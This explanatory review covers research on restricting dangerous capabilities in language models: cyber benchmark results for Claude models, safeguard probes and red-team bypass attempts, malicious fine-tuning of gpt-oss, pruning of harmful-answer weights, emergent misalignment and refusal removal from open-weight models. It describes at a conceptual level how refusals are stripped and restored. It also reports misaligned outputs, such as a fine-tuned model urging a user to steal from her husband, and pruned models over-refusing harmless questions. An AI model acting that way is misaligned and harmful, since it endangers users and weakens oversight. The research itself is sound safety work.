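In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview, its most powerful model, and test new cybersecurity safeguards on weaker models first. A week later it released the first of these, Claude Opus 4.7, to the public. Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them more than other abilities. The announcement doesn't describe these efforts, which may have involved filtering data, leaving out security exercises or training against the skill. The word "experimented" also doesn't indicate how much they changed the released model.

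In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi gives scores from the model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In CyberGym, a model must reproduce known software flaws from a general description. Opus 4.7 scored 73%, compared with 74% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and 83% for Mythos Preview. In another test, a model must produce a working attack on part of an old version of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 1.2% of attempts, Opus 4.6 in 0.8% and Mythos Preview in 72%.

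Opus 4.7 was also notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, so we would expect these flat scores if the efforts had worked. But the share of Firefox attempts that partly succeeded rose from 23% to 45% (or to 35%, according to Anthropic's next system card). The efforts may have limited the skill, or the new model may not have improved enough to finish many attacks.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

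Anthropic describes a different approach for the next two models. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) says that the company "intentionally avoided training" Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and that it had done the same with Opus 4.8, released in May. The cybersecurity chapter of the Opus 4.8 *System Card* (2026) doesn't mention this.

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then exploit it, which are different tasks. Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space that holds 64 characters without checking the name's length. Someone finds the flaw by noticing that a longer name would overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which usually just crashes the program. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must choose overwriting text that makes the program carry out the attacker's commands, despite computers' defences against this.

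Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports three tests that help separate the two tasks, all with the model's safeguards switched off. In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets about 830 starting points in open-source software and must find a flaw without hints, then exploit it. In the Firefox test, it gets 50 kinds of crash and must produce a working exploit, in 250 attempts. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and awards a point for each of 16 steps towards full control. The figures for Mythos Preview come from the earlier card for Opus 4.8.

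| Model | OSS-Fuzz: flaw found | OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | Firefox: complete exploits | ExploitBench points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 8.8% | 5.6 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% | 10.1 |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 | 70.8% | 9.9 |
| Mythos 5 | 80% | 13 | 88.4% | 10.8 |

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5, the stronger model that succeeded Mythos Preview. Anthropic draws the same conclusion from the Firefox test, but that test supplies the crashes, so it is weak evidence of how well the model can find them.

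Opus 5 was clearly worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. The OSS-Fuzz counts are too small to be strong evidence of this, since even Mythos 5 turned only about 2% of the flaws it found into complete exploits. The Firefox test is stronger evidence, because Opus 5 produced 131 complete exploits there and Mythos 5 produced 221. Those exploits would not take over a real browser by themselves, because the test leaves out some of Firefox's defences.

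The comparison with earlier models is less reassuring, because exploit counts rose from 22 working Firefox exploits for Opus 4.8 to 131 for Opus 5 two months later, although Anthropic had trained neither model on cyber tasks. Opus 5 also found more flaws than Mythos Preview and did about as well on ExploitBench. Three months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released a model that matched it on some of these tests, and relied on safeguards to contain the skill.

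The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended ones. Opus 5 completed one simulated attack in eight of ten attempts. In a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any other model had, though it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. These networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which an attacker can often use without writing a difficult new exploit. This may be why Opus 5's shortcomings mattered less there. The simulations also give the model a foothold in the network and have no active defenders.

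### Why coding skill brings hacking skill with it

Anthropic says Opus 5's cyber skill probably comes from general improvement, and the example of the overlong name suggests how. A programmer reviewing that code should notice the missing length check, and has to understand what could go wrong in order to fix it. A model that learns to find and repair bugs is therefore also learning to find security flaws, even when the training isn't labeled "cyber". Leaving this out of training would make the model worse at the work most of its users want.

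Exploitation requires more specialised knowledge, such as how a particular browser arranges its memory. But it also requires persisting through long tasks, running experiments and recovering from mistakes, which companies train coding models to do. That would explain why Opus 5 improved so much at exploitation but still fell short of Mythos 5.

Results from another company's model support this account. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated attack on a company network, as Mythos Preview had done before it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the institute regards such skill as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Consistent with this view, Sonnet 5, a smaller and generally weaker Claude model that Anthropic says it did not optimise for cybersecurity, produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench.

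In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes the model's inability to string many exploits together partly to the decision to leave cyber tasks out of its training. Size may also matter, since thezvi's earlier post credits Mythos Preview's unusually strong general results to its larger size. Opus 5 matches or beats its larger relatives on many coding tests, so its weakness in exploitation seems to reflect more than a general lack of ability. But nobody can say what share of the gap is due to training without comparing Opus 5 to a version trained on cyber tasks.

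### Removing a skill and not teaching it

By its own description, Anthropic did much less with Opus 5 than remove a capability. It did not deliberately train the model to hack, but the model still learned from an enormous amount of code and web text, which presumably included a good deal about security. The system card says Anthropic cleaned and filtered its data in several ways, but not whether it removed material on hacking. Opus 4.7 is closer to capability removal, because Anthropic tried to reduce the model's hacking skill.

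If a model scores high on a task that a removal was meant to prevent, the removal has failed. A high cyber score shows only that avoiding cyber training wasn't enough to limit the model's cyber skills, so the statement that Anthropic avoided such training could still be true.

Leaving a skill out of training probably also gives little protection against someone who can train the model further. Marosi and Antal's chess models learned a missing skill with a small fraction of the usual data because they were already good at chess. Opus 5 already programs well and can write many exploits, so it might need only modest training to catch up with Mythos 5. Anthropic keeps the weights private, so the risk is mainly that someone steals them. The risk would be much more serious for an open-weight model.

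The approach doesn't damage other skills, doesn't require anyone to sort billions of documents, and creates no forget set that someone could steal. For a skill that depends on specialised practice, it may be worth doing because it takes so little effort. But its effect seems likely to shrink as models get better at working things out, whereas filtering medical text and viral proteins had a larger effect on larger models.

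### How long the gap lasted

Later in the summer of 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1, which the company says substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Opus 5.5 followed on September 22, about two months after Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card.

The card's summary reports Opus 5.5's scores and safeguards but not whether Anthropic again avoided cyber tasks in training. Either Anthropic dropped that limit, or general improvements in the model outweighed its effect. In both cases, the company now relies on safeguards around the model. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the model has the safeguards Anthropic developed for its most capable models.

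Cheaper models are also getting stricter cyber safeguards. Sonnet 5 had the same kind of safeguards as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. According to *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026), Sonnet 5.5, released in the same month as Opus 5.5, has the stricter ones that Anthropic had previously kept for its strongest models. Sonnet 5.5 also beat Anthropic's flagship on a coding test, so cheaper models seem to need strict safeguards as their coding skill improves.

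### What the safeguards cost defenders

Opus 5's safeguards use a probe that reads the model's activations during every conversation and a separate language model that examines whatever the probe flags and helps decide whether to block it. These safeguards are a form of suppression, and they affect scores much more than the choice of training does. On CyberGym, Opus 4.8 scored 78.8% without safeguards, only 4 points below Mythos Preview, and 1.0% with them. In the Firefox test, safeguards reduced its working exploits from 22 to none.

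These scores come from straightforward requests, but an attacker would try to disguise harmful ones. Anthropic hired outside testers to do that with Opus 5. One firm spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Two others completed none, one after about 16 hours and the other after 150 automated attempts per task. These results are fairly encouraging, though a determined criminal could spend more than 100 hours trying.

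The same blocks hinder people who protect systems. Software maintainers often reproduce a reported flaw before they fix it, much as CyberGym requires. Anthropic recognised part of the problem and let Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers lack the source code more often than defenders do. But someone checking the security of a commercial product their company has bought usually lacks it too. The safeguards also block exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems.

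Anthropic expected the safeguards on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. In Anthropic's own products, flagged requests are answered by default by Opus 4.8, a weaker model. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily widened the margin of safety while it worked on reducing false alarms, so more harmless requests are presumably blocked in the meantime.

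Anthropic launched the Cyber Verification Program with Opus 4.7 for legitimate security workers. Accepted applicants can use the models with fewer blocks, for example to research vulnerabilities or hunt for bug bounties. Companies can also apply for permission to do penetration testing. When Opus 5 came out, existing members immediately got a less restricted version.

The programme can't add a skill that the model never learned by lifting a block, so a verified defender using Opus 5 still has a model that is worse than Mythos 5 at exploitation. Deletable modules would avoid this, because the company could switch the skill back on for vetted users. With Anthropic's approach, the programme becomes less useful to defenders as the limit in training becomes more effective.

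### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A company can't verify users or block requests once it has published a model's weights. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, in two sizes of about 21 billion and 117 billion parameters. It had filtered harmful material out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, using filters built for GPT-4o, an older model. It also trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, but assumed that someone would try to undo that training.

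*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before releasing it, an approach the company calls malicious fine-tuning. For biology, researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking contests in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The scores were meant to estimate what a capable attacker could do with the public weights.

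They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in both subjects, the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have raised the level of biological skill available to the public, but only slightly. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

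The reasoning is that o3 falls below the threshold and the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could make falls below o3, so gpt-oss falls below the threshold too. This is a better basis for releasing an open-weight model than its ordinary scores, because it holds even if someone removes the model's refusals. It also doesn't depend on the filter working, which matters because the same study found that reducing the biology data did not clearly lower biology scores.

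OpenAI's estimate may not cover the "worst" case. OpenAI has skilled researchers and plenty of computing power, so few attackers in 2025 could have done better. But the weights stay public, and later attackers can use them with better training methods and tools. OpenAI can't withdraw the model if its estimate turns out to be too low.

Comparing a model with other open-weight models makes sense for a single release, because withholding gpt-oss would achieve little if people could download something similar. But if every developer reasons this way, each release can go slightly beyond the last, and the skill of publicly available models keeps rising without anyone taking a large step.

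Anthropic's cyber chapter for Opus 5 reports no equivalent test. Researchers could train the model on the cyber tasks that Anthropic left out and measure how much training it needs to match Mythos 5. If it needed very little, the limit would barely hinder anyone who obtained the weights.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with enough computing power can download gpt-oss and repeat OpenAI's test or run a harsher one, but they can't inspect the training data to see what the filter missed.

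Outsiders can check much less about Claude. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic hasn't disclosed Opus 5's training data and methods, size or design, so the public has to take the company's word that it avoided cyber tasks in training. An ordinary user who tests the model's hacking skill will mostly measure its safeguards. Measuring the underlying skill requires special access from Anthropic.

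Some organisations get access before release, but not always for this purpose. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, spent ten business days testing whether Opus 5.5 could greatly speed up AI research. It did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had met any threshold in its own policies, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. The UK AI Security Institute did test Opus 5's cyber skill, and found it similar to Mythos 5 on network attacks, which makes the limit look less effective than Anthropic's own exploitation tests do. But the institute's results can't show how much more the model could have done if Anthropic had trained it on cyber tasks.

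## Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing its weights, it assumed that someone would undo the model's refusal training. The model's ability to help that person would then depend on the other weights that help it produce harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (April 2026), Orgad and colleagues tried to find those weights and set them to zero.

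To explain how to run a scam, a model needs information about scams, a tendency to comply with the request, and the ability to turn that information into a usable reply. Unlearning and data filtering target the information, and refusal training targets the tendency to comply. Orgad and colleagues asked whether the ability to produce the reply depends on a separate set of weights or on the same weights the model uses to write about other topics.

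### Choosing the weights

The researchers first collected examples of each model giving harmful answers by having a jailbroken version of it respond to 512 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They used 412 of these answers to choose weights and kept the rest to decide how much to prune. To represent ordinary use, they took 412 answers to everyday instructions, leaving out anything related to safety.

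They then estimated how much each weight helps the model produce the harmful answers. If *w* is a weight and *g* is its gradient on those answers, setting the weight to zero changes the model's loss by about

Δ*L* ≈ −*wg*.

A higher loss means that the model has become worse at producing these answers. Suppose a weight of 0.2 has a gradient of −0.5. Setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1, so the weight is a candidate for pruning. A single weight in a real model has a far smaller effect. The estimate is rough because it treats each weight separately, but it takes little compute. One calculation gives the gradients of all the weights, so researchers don't have to delete billions of them one at a time.

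Many of the candidates also matter for ordinary text, so the researchers scored every weight on the ordinary answers too. They removed the weights most important for those answers from the list of candidates and set the remaining candidates to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots similarly compared two datasets, but they pruned whole neurons, each with thousands of weights.

The final set contained 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

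### How harmful the answers still were

Orgad and colleagues scored answers with StrongREJECT, an automated classifier. It gives 0 to a refusal or a harmless reply and 1 to a reply that fully helps with the harmful request. In the hardest test, they disabled each model's refusals and also used a jailbreak, so a low score was unlikely to come from refusal. The table shows the best results they got without lowering a model's score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, by more than 5 percentage points.

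| Model | Harmfulness before pruning | Harmfulness after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.66 | 0.06 |

These test requests came from the same collection as the ones used to choose the weights. On HEx-PHI, a different collection, the same kind of attack scored 0.67 on the intact Llama model and 0.35 on the pruned one. It scored 0.13 on the smaller pruned Qwen model and 0.46 on the larger one. The researchers used different amounts of pruning in the two tests, which may explain some of the gap between their results. Still, the larger Qwen model kept much of its ability to give harmful answers.

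Pruning also helped against jailbreaks that leave a model's refusals in place, though unevenly. It cut scores on one multilingual jailbreak by 99% in all three models. On many-shot jailbreaking, which relies on very long prompts, the pruned Llama model still scored 0.24, compared with 0.43 for the intact one, while the pruned Qwen models scored 0.02 or less.

Some of the low scores come from nonsensical output rather than harmless answers. Under the strongest attack, a pruned model might repeat a single letter or get stuck in a loop. The same models answered trivia questions about as coherently as before pruning, so the damage was fairly specific to harmful requests.

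With the settings used for the main experiments, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the smaller Qwen model. Average scores on a set of other language tests fell by 4 or 5 points. These drops are modest, but larger than one might expect from deleting so few weights.

Standard tests also missed a more serious side effect. The researchers wrote harmless questions about financial advice, where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. The intact Llama model refused 2.3% of the harmless questions, and the pruned one refused 70.1%. The Qwen models rarely refused, but after pruning, the smaller one began 73% of its answers with an apology, up from none.

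### The same weights serve many kinds of harm

If a model used separate weights for harms as different as malware and hate speech, a developer would need to find and prune the weights for every kind of harm. To test this, Orgad and colleagues chose weights using only one category of harmful answer and measured the effect of pruning them on another category, after removing any example that belonged to both. Pruning weights chosen from one category also reduced harmful answers in others. The sets of weights chosen for different harms overlapped more with each other than with the weights behind factual answers.

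A developer who prunes with examples of malware may therefore get some protection against harms that nobody thought to list. The protection would extend only to harmful answers that depend on the same weights, and all the categories in the experiment were familiar ones that models already learn to refuse.

Two controls suggest that the choice of weights matters. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect on harmfulness or general ability. Pruning the weights ranked just below the selected ones reduced harmfulness, but by less, especially under the strongest attack.

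In another control, the researchers applied the method to factual knowledge, using 1,000 TriviaQA questions. As pruning lowered factual accuracy, the ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion, so the method doesn't make every ability look separable. But factual knowledge is very broad, and almost any useful answer requires some of it. A harmless ability of similar scope to harmful answers, such as writing recipes, would be a fairer comparison, and it might be just as separable.

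The chosen weights are few, but they are spread across many layers. When the researchers pruned only those within a limited run of layers, they needed half of Llama's 32 layers to match the full effect, and no run of 8 came close. In the Qwen models, even half the layers weren't enough. Repairing or replacing a few layers therefore can't remove the harmful answers. Refusal depended on a much narrower part of each model.

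### How alignment training changes the model

Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment training not only teaches a model when to refuse but also concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in fewer, more specialised weights. They call this compression. Their evidence is that harmful answers are easier to prune from models that have had this training. For the same loss of 5 points on TriviaQA, pruning cut harmfulness under a jailbreak by 92% in the Llama chat model and by 48% in the Llama model without chat training.

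Comparing two finished models can't show when the change happened, so they used OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Most developers of open-weight models release only the final version, but *Olmo 3* (2025) came with intermediate versions, called checkpoints, from every stage of development. The table shows how much pruning reduced harmfulness at each stage for the 7-billion-parameter model, again with a loss of at most 5 points on TriviaQA.

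| Stage of training | Reduction under a jailbreak | Reduction with refusal disabled too |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1% | – |
| Further training on selected data | 46.4% | – |
| Training on long texts | 70.4% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimization | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, including refusals. The last column shows that much of pruning's apparent success after this stage came from refusal. Pruning raised the share of requests that the model refused from 46% to 96%, but once the researchers disabled refusal, the model could still produce many harmful answers.

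After preference optimization, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, pruning worked well even without refusal. Orgad and colleagues therefore propose that alignment training first adds refusal and later reorganises the weights behind it. Reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards good answers, didn't add to this effect, and it included no further refusal training.

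The results for Mistral 7B support this account. Its developers trained it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training. With refusal disabled, pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 12%. The results for the Qwen models fit less well, because pruning worked almost as well on the versions without chat training as on those with it. Even without chat training, the models refused 40% to 48% of harmful requests under a jailbreak, so the researchers suspect that the pretraining data contained examples of alignment training.

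The OLMo results come from one series of checkpoints in which each stage builds on the last, so the change may have come from preference optimization or from any further training on similar data. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that finding the cause would take a more controlled experiment, such as training copies of the same checkpoint with and without harmful requests in the preference data.

Harmful answers also seem easier to separate from general ability in larger models. In the Qwen chat models, the researchers couldn't separate the two at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion they could, but general ability dropped significantly. The separation was best at 14 and 32 billion. This is encouraging for larger models, but the 32-billion-parameter model scored high on HEx-PHI, so easier separation doesn't guarantee a safer result.

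### Producing harm and recognising it

A content moderator needs a model that can tell when a message is dangerous and explain why. If the model used the same weights to produce harm and to recognise it, pruning them would ruin the model for this work. Orgad and colleagues tested four abilities by asking the model to answer each harmful request, refuse it, say whether it was harmful, or explain why it was harmful.

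Pruning the weights behind harmful answers left refusal intact, and disabling refusal left the model able to give harmful answers. This is a double dissociation, the pattern that Broca's and Wernicke's patients showed for speech. At most 3.3% of the combined weights behind harmful answers and refusal belonged to both sets.

The other two abilities were harder to test, because the pruned models refused almost everything that mentioned harm. The pruned Qwen model, for example, refused 91% of requests to say whether something was harmful. The researchers had to get past these refusals to see what the model could still do. The table gives the results for Llama and the smaller Qwen model.

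| Ability | Llama: before → after | Qwen: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Producing harmful answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Calling harmful requests harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Calling harmless requests harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Explaining the harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

Pruning nearly eliminated harmful answers but did much less damage to the model's ability to recognize and explain harm. This makes sense if the model's knowledge of a subject survives pruning. Explaining that a scam would cost its victims their savings takes some of the same knowledge as planning one, but the model doesn't have to turn that knowledge into instructions.

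The loss is still large enough to matter. The pruned Llama model misclassified 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2% before pruning, which would make it a poor moderator. In Qwen, pruning the weights behind harmful answers lowered the explanation score to 3.9, close to the 3.7 that resulted from pruning the weights behind explanation itself. So explanation in Qwen wasn't clearly separate from harmful answers.

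The reverse test also failed in Llama, because the researchers couldn't remove the model's ability to recognise harm without ruining its factual knowledge and fluency. That leaves a single dissociation, which could mean recognising harm draws on more of the model than producing harmful answers does.

Refusal seems less separate from explanation than harmful answers are. When the researchers removed refusal with an older, much more aggressive pruning method, Qwen wrote fluent but wrong explanations. Asked why it would be harmful to help someone pirate software, it objected that "pirate software" might mean games about pirates.

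An independent study, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), suggests that models learn to recognise harm and to refuse at different times. It tracked OLMo 3's internal representation of moral content, such as the difference between a story about wrongdoing and a neutral one. It compared checkpoints using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions in a model's activations are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the representation already had a similarity of 0.87 to its form at the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning turned it by about 40 degrees, and later stages hardly changed it.

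The finished model's representation of refusal, by contrast, had a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest counterpart in the pretrained model. Disabling refusal reduced the share of requests that OLMo refused from 25% to zero, but changed its moral judgement score by only 0.02. Judging stories differs somewhat from spotting a harmful request, and the finding may not hold for every model. In Llama, Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal drew on moral content much more broadly.

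### Fine-tuning brings back much of the behaviour

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on just 30 examples of harmful answers and tested them on other requests. StrongREJECT scores rose again, in some cases nearly to those of intact models given the same training. Thirty examples could hardly have taught a model the facts it needed to answer requests on many different subjects, so those facts must have remained in the weights after pruning, as the dates did in Deeb and Roger's unlearning experiments.

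But the recovery was incomplete. In one example, the researchers asked for a tool that writes fake reviews of businesses. After fine-tuning, the intact model listed the tool's features and explained how it would invent reviewers. The pruned model only named the tool and described it in one sentence. StrongREJECT scored the two answers at 0.95 and 0.81, although the second was of little use.

The researchers therefore had another language model rate how useful each answer would be to a malicious person, from 1 to 10. The median rating for the intact models was 9. Pruned models got lower ratings, with many more answers between 1 and 4. The attack used only 30 training examples, so it is unclear how well this advantage would hold up against a larger one.

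Pruning was more effective when nobody was trying to undo it. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. After such training, the intact Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.30 without any jailbreak, compared with 0.04 for the pruned model. The benefit was smaller in the larger Qwen model, which scored 0.22 intact and 0.15 pruned.

Pruning suppresses dangerous knowledge without erasing it from the model. It removes some of the weights the model uses to apply that knowledge, so it makes a deeper change than refusal training, but brief fine-tuning can rebuild much of what it removed.

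### Emergent misalignment

A model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes starts to behave badly in other areas too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In one of Orgad and colleagues' examples, a user told a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice that she had had enough of her husband, and the model suggested that she steal from him to gain leverage.

If one set of weights supports many kinds of harm, training on one subject that strengthens those weights might affect all the others. To test this, the researchers used three collections of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. They used 1,000 examples from a collection to choose weights and pruned those weights from a normal chat model. Then they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 other examples and asked it eight open-ended questions. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was harmful,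 coherent and unrelated to the subject of the training.

Pruning the weights behind harmful answers substantially reduced emergent misalignment, while pruning random weights didn't. After the targeted pruning, the model trained on bad medical advice suggested couples' therapy. The weights chosen for the three subjects overlapped more with each other than with the weights behind factual answers.

The pruned models still learned the bad advice and gave it on the training subject as readily as the intact models did, but the behaviour spread less to other subjects. Pruning sometimes had side effects, including a significant loss of coding ability in one Qwen model.

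Emergent misalignment is less closely linked to ordinary harmful answers than the original idea suggests. When the researchers pruned the weights behind harmful answers and then fine-tuned on bad advice, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally and by much less. Helping a user do harm and volunteering harmful advice therefore seem to depend on largely different weights, though compression may still explain why bad behaviour spreads between subjects.

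Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found similar sharing in the attention layers. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same three subjects. They then ranked 368 attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, by how far each moved the model's activations towards those typical of misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

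| Subject of fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed as coherent as before. The test used only nine questions, each asked 16 times, so the percentages are rough. All three copies also started from the same model, which may make them more likely to use the same heads.

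Blocking a shared mechanism may not work for long. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) discourages fine-tuning from strengthening a chosen set of internal features. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. Further training might similarly restore harmful behavior in pruned models through the remaining weights.

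Researchers also disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping training earlier usually prevented it with little loss on the intended task. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training quickly makes such models behave well again, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for answer length. The pruning results may therefore depend on the particular bad-advice datasets used. A developer who can stop training early may also have little reason to prune.

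### Using the method as a defence

Orgad and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept that helps explain how models produce harm. They chose their settings to show that harmful answers can be separated from other abilities, and other settings might reduce harm further. They hope that later methods will directly change the mechanisms that produce harmful answers, in addition to training models to refuse.

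*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) offers a related method for practical use. The method finds and removes weights linked to unsafe behaviour without calculating gradients, so it needs only modest computing power. The paper reports far fewer unsafe answers, more resistance to jailbreaks and little loss of general ability.

Pruning could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because its users can try jailbreaks but can't freely retrain the model. The company would first have to fix the over-refusal, since customers would quickly notice if the model refused harmless questions, such as those about their savings.

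## Removing refusal from open-weight models

Orgad and colleagues used pruning to weaken harmful answers. They also found that refusal depends on almost entirely different weights from the ones they pruned, so someone could remove a model's refusals without removing its ability to give harmful answers. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can try this, and the developer can't recall the copies. Users often call models altered this way "uncensored" or "abliterated".

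### How little of a model refusal needs

In an early study, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested two chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta had trained extensively to be safe. They looked for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks, and found that these made up about 3% of the total. Removing these weights raised the share of harmful requests that the models didn't refuse from zero to over 90%, while scores on ordinary language tests hardly changed. The researchers counted any reply without the usual refusal phrases as a non-refusal, so some of those replies may have been useless.

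By comparison, when Pochinkov and Schoots removed most of a model's accuracy on code, it also lost about a fifth of its accuracy on general text. The measures differ, but refusal looks easier to separate from the rest of a model than coding does. This is probably because refusing is a simple behaviour that developers add late in training. The model only has to recognise a kind of request and decline it, whereas writing code takes many facts and skills.

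Wei and colleagues also froze the weights behind refusal and fine-tuned the rest of the model to test whether refusal would survive. It withstood only slight changes to the other weights, perhaps because fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safeguards. So even a developer who could somehow lock the refusal weights in a published model would gain little protection.

### Tests on 21 models

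*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Two of the nine were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken refusals by accident.

For each model and kind of tampering, they tried many variants and considered only those in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general knowledge test. From these, they chose the variant with the highest score on StrongREJECT, which measures harmful answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

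Every model was vulnerable to at least one kind of tampering. Each model's highest score was above 0.74, and for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models without special defences it was between 0.86 and 0.90.

The limit on lost ability makes these results more worrying, because tampering can also produce a model that is willing to help but no longer able to. Without the limit, the version of Qwen3-8B with the highest StrongREJECT score scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59% before tampering.

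Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering or jailbreaks. One had a worst score 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's, but it scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version. Another was more resistant when the fine-tuning data was harmless, but no more resistant to deliberate attacks.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. Most made almost no difference to the average result of a deliberate attack. Two defences severely damaged the Llama models' general knowledge and still left them open to tampering. Against a much weaker attack, a carefully adjusted defence lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 in one Qwen model and from 0.56 to 0.41 in a Llama model. That could protect a company from accidentally weakening a model it is adapting, but an attacker can get around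 the defence with more intensive training.

Early tests on two larger models suggest that size doesn't make models more resistant. Under the same kind of attack, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller version.

All these tests concern refusal, so they don't show what happens to a model that never learned the dangerous material. StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing an answer is, not whether its instructions would work.

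### Knowledge and willingness

To estimate how much danger a model's refusals are holding back, researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measured knowledge and willingness separately. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on hazardous subjects × share of dangerous requests it answers.

The safety gap is how much this product rises when someone removes the safeguards.

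The study tested five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their refusals. It measured accuracy on biology with the WMDP questions, which are mild enough that models rarely refuse them, and willingness to answer with 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons.

Accuracy rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing refusal barely changed it. But removal raised the share of dangerous requests that the models answered, from under 5% in most of the unmodified models to as much as 95% afterward.

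Suppose every model answered 5% of dangerous requests when intact and 95% after refusal was removed. The product would rise by about 0.5 for the smallest model (from 0.03 to 0.52) and by nearly 0.8 for the largest (from 0.04 to 0.81). The intact models would look almost equally safe despite a large difference in knowledge. Similarly, Dombrowski and colleagues found that the product stayed below 0.05 for most intact models, whatever their size, but grew with size once refusal was removed. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5.

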